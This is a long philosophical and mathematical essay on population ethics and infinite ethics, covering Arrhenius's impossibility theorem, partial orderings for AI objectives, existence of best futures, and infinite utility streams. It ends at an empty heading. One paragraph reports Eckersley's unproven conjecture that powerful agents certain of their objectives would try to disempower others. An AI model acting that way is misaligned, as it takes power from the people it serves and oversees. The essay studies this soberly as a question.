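Rachels concluded that "better than" is not transitive. Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), argues that this could be so because the considerations that matter may depend on which two things we compare. Duration can make up for a small difference in intensity between neighbours in the series, but the difference between agony and an itch may matter so much that duration cannot make up for it. If Temkin is right, no future has a value independent of the alternatives we compare it with, so we can't calculate expected value, which requires such values.

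Many philosophers would rather reject one of the judgements than transitivity. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, compares spectrum arguments to the ancient paradox in which losing one hair never makes anyone bald, so a man with no hair isn't bald. This reasoning must go wrong somewhere, even though no particular hair makes the difference. Thomas suggests that some step in a spectrum may likewise fail to be an improvement, although it is indeterminate which one. This is plausible for a series of a hundred small steps, but less so for A, A+ and B, where there are only three comparisons and each seems clear by itself.

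In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang uses parity to explain such series. She wants to keep the idea that a large gain in quantity can compensate for a small loss in quality. Even with that compensation, the next population may be on a par with the previous one rather than better. Parity is not transitive, so a series in which each population is on a par with the next can still end with one that is worse than the first.

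### One of Arrhenius's theorems

Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of theorems that limit what any formula for comparing populations can achieve, so a cleverer formula may not escape these cycles. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) presents one of these theorems, which uses four conditions that each apply when other things are equal.

- **Quality.** Some population in which everyone has an equally excellent life is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large.
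- **Inequality aversion.** Take any group of well-off people and any two lower levels of welfare. If we add enough people at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level instead.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations have the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone who already exists better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make a population worse.

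No complete and transitive ordering can satisfy all four conditions. To see why, let Q be the excellent population described in the quality condition, with everyone at level 100. A second population has the same people at level 101, plus a very large group at level 1. By dominance addition, the second population is not worse than Q, so in a complete ordering it is at least as good as Q.

Moving everyone in this enlarged population to level 2 gives a population that is at least as good, by inequality aversion, provided the added group was large enough. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 then gives a better population, by egalitarian dominance. By transitivity, this last population is better than Q. But everyone in it has a life barely worth living, so the quality condition implies that Q is at least as good. The conditions therefore contradict each other.

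The theorem covers every possible formula, but it doesn't show that a best population is impossible. A complete ordering that violates one of the four conditions can have a best member, so how much the theorem matters depends on how confident we are in all four. The theorem applies even to finite populations, and infinite ones can create further gaps.

### What to give up

Total utilitarianism ranks populations by total welfare, so it violates the quality condition and implies the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers, including Michael Huemer, defend that conclusion. But if more people with lives worth living could always be added, the total could always be higher, and there would again be no best world.

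Average utilitarianism gives up dominance addition instead. It also implies that adding people whose lives are full of suffering can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living, which Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion. If ten billion people live at level 100, adding 990 billion people at level 1 lowers the average to 1.99, while adding ten billion people at −50 lowers it only to 25.

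Thomas doubts the inequality aversion condition, which he thinks does not properly reflect why people care about equality. In the proof, everyone in Q goes from an excellent life to one barely worth living, and the only gain is that enough other people move from level 1 to level 2. Someone can value equality and still think that no number of such small gains outweighs the loss.

Late in his life, Parfit defended a view of this sort. He held that every extra life worth living adds value, and that this value does not diminish as more lives are added, but that many excellent lives are better than any number of much worse ones. Thomas argues that these claims conflict once we consider risk. Let A contain many excellent lives, let Z contain more lives that are barely worth living, and let Z+ be like Z but with ten times as many people. Compare a guarantee of Z+ with a gamble that gives a 1% chance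 of A and a 99% chance of Z. If the guarantee is better, then the difference in value between A and Z is less than 100 times the difference between Z+ and Z. But if extra lives never lose value, a large enough population of lives like those in Z will exceed Z by more than 100 times that difference, and so be better than A, which contradicts Parfit's claim about excellent lives.

Parfit could reply that any chance of A, however small, is better than a guarantee of Z+. Few people would accept this if the chance were one in a trillion trillion. Thomas's argument doesn't depend on precise values, so calling the comparison between A and Z imprecise is not enough to answer it.

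The remaining option is to let the ordering be incomplete. Parfit suggested earlier that A+ might be neither worse than A nor at least as good. Critical-band utilitarianism, which Nebel examines, develops this idea. It subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare and adds up the results. Since it is unclear what the critical level should be, the theory uses a range of levels. One population is at least as good as another only if its sum is at least as large at every level in the range. Suppose the range is from 0 to 5. The sums for the three populations, in billions, are as follows.

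| Population | Sum at critical level 0 | Sum at critical level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 950 |
| A+ | 2,000 | −3,000 |
| B | 3,000 | −2,000 |

B has a larger sum than A+ at every level, so it is better. A has a smaller sum than both at level 0 and a larger sum than both at level 5, so it is incomparable with them. There is no longer a cycle, and A and B are both maximal, but neither is best.

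This also has drawbacks. A+ is not better than A, even though ten billion people are better off in A+ and nobody is harmed. B is not worse than A, which is still a weak form of the repugnant conclusion. Raising the bottom of the range to 4 would make A better than B, but it would also make adding 990 billion people at level 1 worse than adding ten billion at −1, which is the sadistic conclusion again.

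Broome also objects that the incomparability is arbitrary. Observatory and Village offer different goods, whereas A+ just has more people than A and more of the same good. Nebel agrees, and thinks incomparability between populations should come from different dimensions of well-being, not from differences in size. Qizilbash (2007) replies that parity supplies a rationale, and that Broome's own view, on which the comparison is vague, is open to similar objections.

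### Partial orderings for AI

Eckersley applied these theorems to the goals that designers give AI systems. Designers commonly specify a goal with an objective function, which gives each outcome a number and so puts all outcomes in a complete and transitive order. If the system's decisions affect who lives and how well, Arrhenius's theorems apply to it. Eckersley's examples include autonomous weapons and software that allocates doctors' time. He argues that the theorems apply equally to measures governments already use, such as the quality-adjusted life years that Britain's National Health Service uses to compare treatments.

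Learning the objective from people would not avoid the problem. A system that learns a complete ordering must still violate one of the conditions, and the people who train it may give answers that form a cycle. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to choose which condition to violate while people disagree so much about the conditions. He recommends giving high-stakes systems a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

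He proves that at least two of the comparisons in a cycle must be left open. Suppose a system treats population B as better than population A+, and population A as better than B, but leaves A and A+ unranked. By transitivity, A is better than A+, so they are ranked after all. Critical-band utilitarianism leaves two comparisons open by making A incomparable with both A+ and B.

Eckersley also considers a system that assigns probabilities to different complete orderings. Every ordering of A, A+ and B violates at least one of the paradox's three judgements, so the probabilities of violating each judgement must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a third or more. In general, for a cycle of n steps, at least one judgement must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. This minimum is 25% for the four-condition theorem but only 1% for a spectrum of a hundred lives,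 so a system could be 99% confident in each judgement in the spectrum and still have consistent probabilities. That fits Thomas's suggestion that such a series contains a mistake that nobody can locate.

A system with a partial ordering still has to act when its options are unranked. Eckersley suggests it could ask for human supervision, look harder for a clearly better action or do nothing, and admits that none of his suggestions is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that uncertain ones will do so only if the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and neither follows from theorems about comparing populations, because both are claims about how agents behave.

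The theorems give designers less guidance than Eckersley takes from them. They show that any complete ordering conflicts with some plausible condition for some possible populations, but not that they will conflict in the decisions a system actually faces. Software that schedules operations may never have to compare ten billion excellent lives with a trillion poor ones. Eckersley replies that the same tensions already affect small decisions about length of life, quality of life and fertility. These tensions matter more for a system meant to bring about the best future, which would have to compare populations of very different sizes.

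*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. It argues that a single number for each outcome cannot represent values that people don't trade off against each other, and that an agent can be rational without maximising expected value. It discusses two alternatives to a single number, which are partial orderings and objectives with several separate scores. With such an objective, a system could rule out futures that are worse in every respect, as Drift and Ruin were in the earlier example, without having to rank Garden and Academy.

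## Uncountably many futures and the existence of a best one

Even two or three futures can lack a best one if they are incomparable or ranked in a cycle. A real planner has far more futures to compare, possibly infinitely many, but their number alone does not rule out a best one.

### Countable and uncountable sets

A set is countable if all its members can be put in a list, even an endless one. The whole numbers are countable. So are the positive fractions, because they can be listed by the sum of their numerator and denominator, starting with those where the sum is 2, then 3, and so on, so that every fraction eventually appears.

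The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable. Suppose someone claims to have listed them all as endless decimals. We can build a new decimal whose first digit is 4 if the first digit of the first number on the list is 5, and 5 otherwise. We choose its second digit in the same way from the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new decimal differs from every number on the list in at least one place, so the list was incomplete.

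A cardinal number measures the size of a set. Two sets have the same cardinal number if we can pair off their members with none left over. The whole numbers and the even numbers have the same cardinal number, since we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. The set of real numbers has a larger cardinal number than either.

Cantor also proved that there is no largest cardinal number, because any set has more subsets than members. A set of three things, for example, has eight subsets. For an infinite set, suppose that each member is paired with a subset and that no subset is left over. The members that do not belong to the subsets they are paired with form a subset themselves, so some member must be paired with it. But that member would belong to this subset if and only if it did not, which is impossible.

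There are uncountably many possible futures if even one feature of them can vary continuously. For example, if a civilisation can send a probe at any moment in the next hour, there are uncountably many futures, even if they differ only in when the probe leaves.

Suppose a probe can leave at any instant within a given hour, and a later departure is always better. If the hour includes its last instant, that instant is the best time to leave. If the probe must leave before the hour ends, it could always leave a little later, so no time is best. Similarly, the numbers from 0 to 1 are uncountable whether or not 1 is included, but they have a greatest member only if it is. The sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on has no greatest member either, though it is countable.

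For an infinite set of futures, then, we need to know whether there is a complete ordering, whether numbers can represent it, and whether it has a top element. A yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

### Filling the gaps in an ordering

In 1930, Edward Szpilrajn proved that any transitive partial ordering can be extended to a complete one without changing any comparison it already contains. Garden and Academy, for example, were incomparable because Garden had more happiness and Academy more knowledge. We can declare Garden better, add whatever comparisons transitivity then requires, and repeat this for the next unranked pair. With finitely many futures, this process ends in a complete ordering.

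With infinitely many futures, the process of ordering them may never end, and the usual proof that a complete ordering exists relies on the axiom of choice. The axiom states that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a set containing one member of each, even if nobody can give a rule for picking them. In Bertrand Russell's illustration, someone with infinitely many pairs of shoes can follow the rule of taking every left shoe, but no similar rule works for infinitely many pairs of identical socks. Because the proof shows that a complete ordering exists without producing one, a planner could not consult it.

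The theorem shows that unranked pairs involve no contradiction, since some complete ordering agrees with every comparison we have made. It does not show that one of two incomparable futures was really better, because we could equally have declared Academy better than Garden. But the three judgements of the mere addition paradox form a cycle, so no complete and transitive ordering contains them all.

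Ranking the unranked pairs can't create a best future if every future has a better one, because each will still have a better one afterwards. If some future is maximal, at least one way of ranking those pairs makes it best. But some rankings make Garden best and others make Academy best, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

### Turning the ordering into numbers

One way to complete the ordering of Garden and Academy is to compare happiness first and use knowledge only to break ties. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words in the same way, by first letter and then by second. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, we can represent the ordering with a single score by multiplying happiness by 11 and adding knowledge. Garden gets 103 and Academy gets 64, and no gain in knowledge can make up for losing a point of happiness.

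If the scores can be any real numbers from 0 to 10, no formula will work. Suppose there were one. For each level of happiness, compare the future that has that much happiness and no knowledge with the future that has the same happiness and 10 points of knowledge. The second future is better, so it has a higher value, which leaves an interval between the two values. The intervals for different levels of happiness cannot overlap, because every future at a higher level is better than every future at a lower one. Each interval contains a fraction, so every level of happiness would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because there are uncountably many levels of happiness and only countably many fractions.

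The economist Gerard Debreu showed that numbers can represent a complete and transitive ordering if and only if there is a countable list of futures such that, whenever one future is better than another, some future on the list lies between them or ties with one of them. Such a list is enough because we can use it to score every future. We give the first future on the list a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. To score a future, we add up the weights of the listed futures, counting each weight twice if the listed future is worse and once if it ties. If X is better than Y, the listed future that lies between them or ties with one of them adds more to X's score than to Y's, so X scores higher.

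Debreu's condition requires a countable list of futures such that, whenever one future is better than another, some future on the list ranks between them or ties with one of them. A countable set of futures always meets this condition, because the list can include all of them. The lexicographic ordering of real-valued scores, which ranks futures by happiness first, fails it because the list would need a separate future for each of uncountably many levels of happiness.

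Yet that ordering has a best future, the one with 10 points of each. A best future can therefore exist even when no assignment of numbers represents the ordering. But without such numbers to average, a planner cannot rank gambles by a single expected value.

### When there is a top

By a standard theorem, a best future exists if the set of futures is compact and their value is upper semicontinuous.

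If a fixed, finite list of real numbers describes each future, a set of futures is compact when it is bounded, meaning that none of the numbers can grow without limit, and closed, meaning that it includes every future that its members approach more and more closely. The departure times from the start of the hour to its last instant form a compact set, but without the last instant the set is not closed. The earlier civilisation that could save its fuel for ever had no best date because its set of dates was unbounded.

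Value is upper semicontinuous if it never drops suddenly at a limit. For example, if a series of futures approaches some future F, and each of them is worth at least 10, then F must be worth at least 10 too. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) extends the definition to orderings without numbers, which are upper semicontinuous if, for any given future, the futures at least as good as it form a closed set.

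A short proof uses these sets of "at least as good" futures, which economists call upper contour sets. A best future is one that belongs to all of them. Among any finite number of futures, one is at least as good as all the others, so it belongs to the upper contour set of each. Any finite number of upper contour sets therefore have a member in common. *Existence and uniqueness of maximal elements for preference relations* (2023) calls this the finite intersection property. On one standard definition, a set is compact if any collection of its closed subsets with this property has a member common to all of them. So if the set of futures is compact and the upper contour sets are closed, some future belongs to every upper contour set and is therefore a best one.

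The civilisation that wanted to signal to other stars had a compact set of plans, since it could spend any amount of energy from 0 to 1,000 units on the signal. It had no best plan because the total value dropped suddenly when it spent nothing. If the value had jumped upwards there instead, because silence rather than the signal was worth the extra 50, spending nothing would have been the best plan.

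These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a best future to exist. In the lexicographic ordering, a future with slightly more than 5 points of happiness and no knowledge is better than one with 5 of each. As the extra happiness shrinks to zero, these futures approach one with 5 points of happiness and no knowledge, which is worse than the one with 5 of each. So the ordering is not upper semicontinuous, although it has a best future.

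### The cake that could last for ever

Suppose a civilisation has one cake and infinitely many days on which to eat it. The well-being on each day is the square root of the amount of cake eaten that day, so an extra slice adds more well-being on a day with little cake than on a day with a lot. Every day counts equally, however distant.

A plan to eat 0.64 of the cake on one day and 0.04 on another gives well-being of 0.8 and 0.2 on those days, or 1 in total. Eating 0.34 on each day uses the same amount of cake and gives a total of about 1.17. Because of the diminishing returns, any plan with unequal amounts on two days can be improved by eating the average of the two amounts on each of those days.

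That leaves only plans to eat the same amount every day. Any positive daily amount eventually uses up the cake; a thousandth of it a day, for example, lasts a thousand days. The only constant plan that never runs out is to eat nothing, which is worse than eating the whole cake today. So no plan is best or even maximal. The argument doesn't require adding up infinitely many days, because each plan differs from a better one on at most two days.

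The theorem about compact sets helps explain this. Two plans count as close if they are nearly the same for many days from the start. The set of possible plans is then compact, but value drops at a limit. Eating a hundredth of the cake on each of 100 days gives a total well-being of 10, and eating a ten-thousandth on each of 10,000 days gives 100. As the slices get thinner, these plans approach the plan of eating nothing, which gives 0.

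Discounting the future removes the drop. If each day counts for 90% as much as the day before, the best plan is to eat 19% of the cake on the first day and, each day after that, 81% as much as the day before. But discounting gives the same well-being less weight merely because it comes later, which violates fairness conditions for endless futures.

A best plan also exists if the cake cannot be divided below a certain size. If it consists of a million crumbs, eating one crumb a day on any million days is best, so infinitely many plans tie for best.

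### A multiverse with everything worth creating

The cake problem arises because a fixed resource can always be spread more thinly. Philosophers of religion face the opposite problem, because God is not limited to a fixed resource and can always create more. In *Theism, Possible Worlds, and the Multiverse*, Kraay (2010) sets out in full his proposal of a multiverse to which nothing worthwhile could be added.

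Kraay distinguishes worlds from universes. A universe is a collection of things connected in space and time that nothing outside it, except God, affects. A possible world may contain many universes. Kraay supposes that only universes above some threshold of value are worth creating, and he considers the world that contains all of those universes and no others. Any different world must leave out a universe worth creating or include one that is not. Kraay thinks either change makes the world worse, so this multiverse is the only best world. This could be true even if every universe could be better, because the best world does not need to contain a best universe.

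Kraay considers an objection based on averages. Suppose there are 1,000 universes worth creating, numbered from worst to best. A world with only universes 101 to 1,000 has a higher average value than his multiverse, which contains all 1,000. He replies that adding the other hundred would still improve the smaller world, since each is worth creating. Someone who ranks worlds by their average value would not accept this, so his argument assumes that adding good things makes the whole better.

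It also assumes that all the worthwhile universes can exist together. *In Defense of No Best World* (Rubio 2019) argues that they cannot. If a world could contain two copies of a good universe, it could presumably contain three, or any other number. Whatever cardinal number of copies Kraay's multiverse contains, there is a larger cardinal, and a world with that many copies would be better. To be the best, Kraay's multiverse would have to contain more copies than any cardinal number.

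Rubio thinks there cannot be so many universes. If there were, each cardinal number could be paired with a different universe. Rubio adopts a proposed axiom that all the things that are not sets, such as tables, people and universes, form a set. Given this and the usual axioms, the cardinal numbers would form a set too. There would then be a largest cardinal number, but Cantor proved that there is none.

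Kraay rejects exact copies, on the principle that two things cannot have all the same properties. In *The Theistic Multiverse* (Kraay 2012), he listed the problem of duplicates among the main objections to theistic multiverse theories. He noted that the principle is controversial, and that physics might rule out duplicate universes even if the principle is false.

Rubio's argument does not need exact copies, however. He imagines a universe in which a mathematician such as Kurt Gödel has a favourite number. Gödel could have chosen any cardinal number, so there is a slightly different universe for each one. Rubio also gives an example from physics for anyone who doubts that a human could think of so many numbers. Particles called bosons can occupy the same place, and John Hawthorne and Gabriel Uzquiano have argued that any cardinal number of them could be stacked at one point. Adding a stack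 of a different size to a remote corner of a good universe gives another universe that is just as good.

This version doesn't assume that more universes are better, because Kraay's definition requires his multiverse to include every universe worth creating. Kraay could deny that the things that are not sets form a set, or that universes can vary in so many ways. He could also include just one universe from each group of trivial variants, but then the choice of variant would not matter, so several multiverses would tie for best.

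In *Against the Theistic Multiverse*, Uckelman derives ties differently. She considers universes that differ only in the number of grains of sand on a beach. If a multiverse contains infinitely many of these, she argues, removing one cannot change its value, so infinitely many multiverses are equally good. Her argument needs only a countable infinity of universes, but one could dispute that losing one good thing out of infinitely many makes no difference.

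Rubio says he has only answered an argument for a best world, not proved that there is none. His objection also does little to rule out a best feasible future, because it depends on worlds that can contain any cardinal number of things, which no civilisation with limited matter and energy could build.

### Are the feasible futures finite in number?

Physics may limit feasible futures much more severely. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information. By his formula, a kilogram of matter within a sphere one metre in radius can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits. The number of distinguishable states is therefore at most 2 raised to that power, which is finite.

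Energy also limits how quickly a physical system can change from one distinguishable state to another. A civilisation with limited space, energy and time would therefore have only finitely many distinguishable histories. If futures that nobody could tell apart are equally good, a complete and transitive ordering would guarantee a best one.

This reasoning fails if time has no limit. Suppose a civilisation lasts for ever and has two possible states each day. Each of its possible histories can be written as an endless string of zeros and ones, and Cantor's argument shows that there are uncountably many such strings. The accelerating expansion of the universe seems to limit the region that humanity can reach, but that alone does not limit how long humanity can last.

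A system with finitely many distinguishable states can still have uncountably many states. A quantum bit, the simplest quantum system, has at most two states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty, but its possible states form a continuous range, which physicists picture as points on the surface of a sphere. If a future's value could depend on exactly which of these states occurred, there would still be uncountably many futures to rank. But the sphere's surface is closed and bounded, and therefore compact, so a best state would exist as long as value never dropped suddenly at the limit of a sequence of states.

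So physical limits could guarantee a best future even if there are infinitely many feasible futures, but they would not resolve incomparability or cycles.

### Close enough to the best

If there is no best future, a planner might settle for one whose value is within a small margin of the least upper bound. If that bound exists, some future falls within the margin, however small it is.

Whether total well-being is bounded depends on how well-being is measured. Suppose that eating an amount x of the cake gives a well-being of x/(1 + x) instead of √x. Spreading the cake more evenly is still always better, so there is no best plan. But a day's well-being is never more than the amount of cake eaten that day, so no plan can give a total of more than 1.

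| Days over which the cake is shared equally | Total with the square root | Total with x/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 999 | 31.6 | 0.999 |

Under the second measure, someone who shares the cake over 999 days can gain at most 0.001 from a better plan. Under the first measure, the possible gain is unlimited, so no plan is within any fixed distance of the best.

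The order of the futures does not determine which measure to use. If we take futures with values 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and value them at 1, 2, 3 and so on instead, their order stays the same but their values no longer have an upper bound. To choose between the two scales, we have to compare gambles. On the original scale, an even chance of the first or the ninety-ninth future is worth 0.745, slightly less than a guarantee of the third, which is worth 0.75. On the new scale, the same gamble is worth 50, as much as a guarantee of the fiftieth. Someone who can rank futures but not gambles therefore cannot say whether any future is nearly the best.

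A margin stated as a percentage also needs a zero point. If we add 100 to every value in the original series, the first future is worth 100.5 and the bound is 101, so that future's share of the bound rises from 50% to about 99.5%. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid this ambiguity by giving extinction a value of 0.

### The best option anyone has found

Even when a best future exists, a search may never find it. A planner choosing among futures that differ in 1,000 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰¹ to consider. In practice, people compare the futures that they or their tools happen to generate.

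Shu (2026), in *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems*, distinguishes the best option a search has visited, the best it could have reached with its methods and budget, and the best that exists. Suppose these are worth 60, 70 and 100. The search falls short by 40, 10 because it searched badly among the options it could reach and 30 because it could not reach better ones. A more thorough search of the same kind could recover only the 10. Recovering the rest would require a method that generates different options.

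A search can reach only some of the feasible futures. A panel that considers only futures governed by nation states, for example, may choose the best of them and still miss a better feasible future without nation states. To claim that its choice is the best feasible future, the panel would need some reason to think that the futures it left out are no better.

We can sometimes have such a reason without looking at the other options. With the second measure of well-being, we know without examining every plan that sharing the cake over 99 days comes within 1% of the bound, because no plan can give more well-being than there is cake. A planner who claims that a whole future is nearly the best needs a similar limit on how good the unexamined futures could be.

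## Futures with infinitely many people or no end

A civilisation that lasted forever or filled an endless universe would contain infinitely many people. We can describe such a future with an infinite list of welfare levels, one for each person. For now, we assume that the same people exist in every future, so two futures differ only in how well off each person is.

### Why adding up fails

If infinitely many people each have a welfare of 1 in one future and 2 in another, the second is plainly better, but both totals are infinite. If the welfare levels are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, there is no total, because the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Averages can also miss an improvement. If everyone is at 1 and a single person rises to 5, the average of the first n people still approaches 1 as n grows.

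Economists usually get finite totals by discounting. If each generation counts 90% as much as the one before, a future in which every generation has a welfare of 1 is worth 10. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a philosopher and economist, called it "ethically indefensible" to give later generations less weight. Much of the later work in economics is a search for a ranking of endless futures that treats generations equally and still counts every gain.

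- Strong Pareto: if someone is better off in A than in B and nobody is worse off, A is better.
- Finite anonymity: rearranging the welfare levels of finitely many people gives an equally good future.
- Full anonymity: any rearrangement of welfare levels gives an equally good future, even one that moves infinitely many of them.
- Permutation invariance: if A is at least as good as B, and we rearrange the levels in both futures in the same way, the rearranged A is at least as good as the rearranged B.

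Full anonymity contradicts strong Pareto, even though it seems like the natural way to express impartiality. To see why, imagine a row of people that extends forever in both directions.

| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in A | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Welfare in B | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |

Moving every level in A one place to the right produces B, so full anonymity implies that A and B are equally good. But person 0 is better off in A and nobody is worse off, so strong Pareto implies that A is better.

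Finite anonymity avoids the contradiction because the shift moves infinitely many levels. Permutation invariance avoids it because it requires shifting both futures. Shifting A gives B, and shifting B gives a future C in which the ones begin at person 2. If A is better than B, then B must be better than C, and it is.

### The price of a complete ordering

Strong Pareto and finite anonymity do not conflict, but Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete, transitive and continuous ordering satisfies both when welfare levels can be any number from 0 to 1. An ordering is continuous in his sense if, whenever future A is better than future B, every future close enough to A is also better than every future close enough to B. The distance between two futures is the least upper bound of the gaps in individual people's welfare. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021) state Diamond's result in *On social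 welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that an ordering does exist, for the same range of levels, if we drop continuity. He started from a partial ordering, in which A is better than B if we can rearrange finitely many of the levels in A so that someone is better off than in B and nobody is worse off. He then extended it to a complete ordering using Szpilrajn's theorem, which relies on the axiom of choice. Svensson also argued that continuity is partly a value judgement when the lists are infinite.

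His ordering has no numerical scale. Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, showed that no assignment of numbers to futures satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if the assignment need not be continuous. The result holds even when there are only two possible welfare levels.

In a short version of the proof, each person is assigned a different real number between 0 and 1, and every such number belongs to someone. For each such number r, let X(r) be the future in which everyone whose number is below r has a welfare of 1 and everyone else has 0. Let Y(r) be the same, except that one more person has 1. By strong Pareto, Y(r) is better than X(r).

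For any number s larger than r, infinitely many people have fractions between r and s. All of them have 1 in X(s), but at most one of them does in Y(r). If the extra person in Y(r) is not among them, we can use finite anonymity to swap that person's level with that of someone who is. X(s) is then better than Y(r) by strong Pareto. So if numbers represented the ordering, the interval between the values of X(r) and Y(r) would lie wholly below the interval for any larger s. There would then be uncountably many separate intervals, which is impossible for the same reason that no numerical scale can represent the lexicographic ordering of happiness and knowledge.

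A planner can use the lexicographic ordering without numbers because its rule is easy to state, but the orderings that Svensson proved to exist have no such rule. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured this in 2003, and Luc Lauwers and William Zame later confirmed it using different methods.

Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, used probability. Suppose there are two welfare levels, 0 and 1, and we create two futures by tossing a coin for each person in each future. Rearranging finitely many people does not affect which future is better, and by a standard theorem, any event unaffected by such rearrangements has a probability of 0 or 1, if it has a probability. Suppose "the first future is better" has one. Each future is equally likely to be better, so both probabilities must be 0, and the two futures are almost certain to be equally good. But if we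 turn over one person's coin in the first future, we get another random future, which must also be almost certain to tie with the second. By strong Pareto, one version of the first future is better than the other, so they cannot both tie with the second. Therefore "the first future is better" has no probability.

Proving that such a set exists requires a strong form of the axiom of choice. The axioms that suffice for almost all of formal economics therefore leave open whether any such ordering exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can prove that an ordering defined by a formula satisfies the conditions. When welfare can be any number from 0 to 1, Zame's results hold even if Pareto covers only cases in which everyone is better off. Lauwers's 2010 proof needs only two welfare levels. It uses the ordering to derive a non-Ramsey set, another object that no one can construct. This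 is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and others outside it.

Zame also claimed that, in almost all pairs of futures, any ranking with finite anonymity would put neither future above the other. Greinecker and Nielsen disproved this in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction that shares his title, by showing that complete orderings with finite anonymity exist that rank one future strictly above the other in almost every pair. Zame's other results stand. The trouble with these orderings is that nobody can find out which future they put first.

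A best future may still exist without such an ordering. If welfare runs from 0 to 1 and the same people exist in every possible future, strong Pareto alone ranks the future in which everyone has welfare 1 above all others. The lack of an ordering matters when that future is not feasible and some people can gain only if others lose.

### Ignoring some gains

One way to recover a numerical ranking is to weaken Pareto so that a future counts as better only when enough generations gain. Economists have worked out in some detail how much weaker it must be. The table covers cases where nobody loses, finite anonymity holds and there are at least two welfare levels.

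| Generations that must gain for a future to count as better | Sets of welfare levels that allow a numerical ranking |
|---|---|
| At least one | None |
| Infinitely many | None |
| A group whose share of the first n generations keeps returning to nearly 100% as n grows | None |
| A group whose share of the first n generations eventually stays above some positive fraction | Finite sets |
| A group whose share of the first n generations approaches 100% | Finite sets |
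| All but finitely many | Sets containing no copy of the integers |
| Every one | Sets containing no copy of the integers |

The result about a share that keeps returning to nearly 100% comes from Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti's *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020). The most recent addition, almost weak Pareto, is the condition on all but finitely many generations. Dubey and Laguzzi studied it in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026). A copy of the integers is a series of levels that continues without end both upwards and downwards, like …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. The fractions between 0 and 1 contain a copy, but the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on do not, because every group of them has a lowest member. Where there is a copy, complete orderings that satisfy the two conditions still exist, but no one can construct one.

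Dubey and Laguzzi describe the ranking explicitly for the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. The future with fewer people at level 1 is better. If the counts are equal and finite, we compare the counts at level 2, and so on up. If both futures have infinitely many people at the level being compared, they tie. This rule satisfies even full anonymity, since no rearrangement changes how many people are at each level.

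However, the rule is hard to accept as a measure of how good a future is. If everyone is at level 1, raising one person, or even a billion people, to level 5 makes no difference. The rule also ranks a future with one person at level 1 and everyone else at a million below a future with everyone at 2. The result shows that an explicit, impartial numerical ranking is possible, but this one ignores most of what a planner might care about.

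### Overtaking

The alternative is to keep strong Pareto and accept that some futures are unranked. The oldest partial ranking of this kind grew out of Ramsey's work, and several economists gave it its modern form in the 1960s. In this ranking, one future overtakes another if its running total is higher from some point on.

Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, adapts an example from Derek Parfit. A society with one person in each period can conserve a resource or deplete it. Conservation gives everyone a welfare of 2, while Depletion gives the first two people 3 and everyone after them 1.

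| Running total after period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Depletion | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Conservation is ahead from the fifth period onwards, so it is better. But overtaking cannot rank a future with the levels 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … against one with 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …. Their running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, and the lead changes in every period. If we draw the levels at random, the lead almost always keeps changing for ever, so overtaking leaves most pairs of futures unranked. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) proved in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that no assignment of numbers to futures can preserve all the rankings that overtaking does give.

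Overtaking also depends on the order in which we list people. Suppose two people in every three have a welfare of 1 in future A and 0 in future B, while the remaining third have 0 in A and 1 in B. If we repeatedly list two people from the first group and then one from the second, A is ahead from the start. But both groups are infinite, so we can also list the same people by repeatedly taking one from the first group and then two from the second. B is then ahead from the fifth person on, although nobody's welfare has changed in either future.

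Overtaking violates permutation invariance. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, think this conflicts with Ramsey's reason for rejecting discounting, which was that a person's place in time should not matter. They add that if infinitely many people live at the same time, there is no natural order to list them in.

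### Askell's argument and the sum of differences

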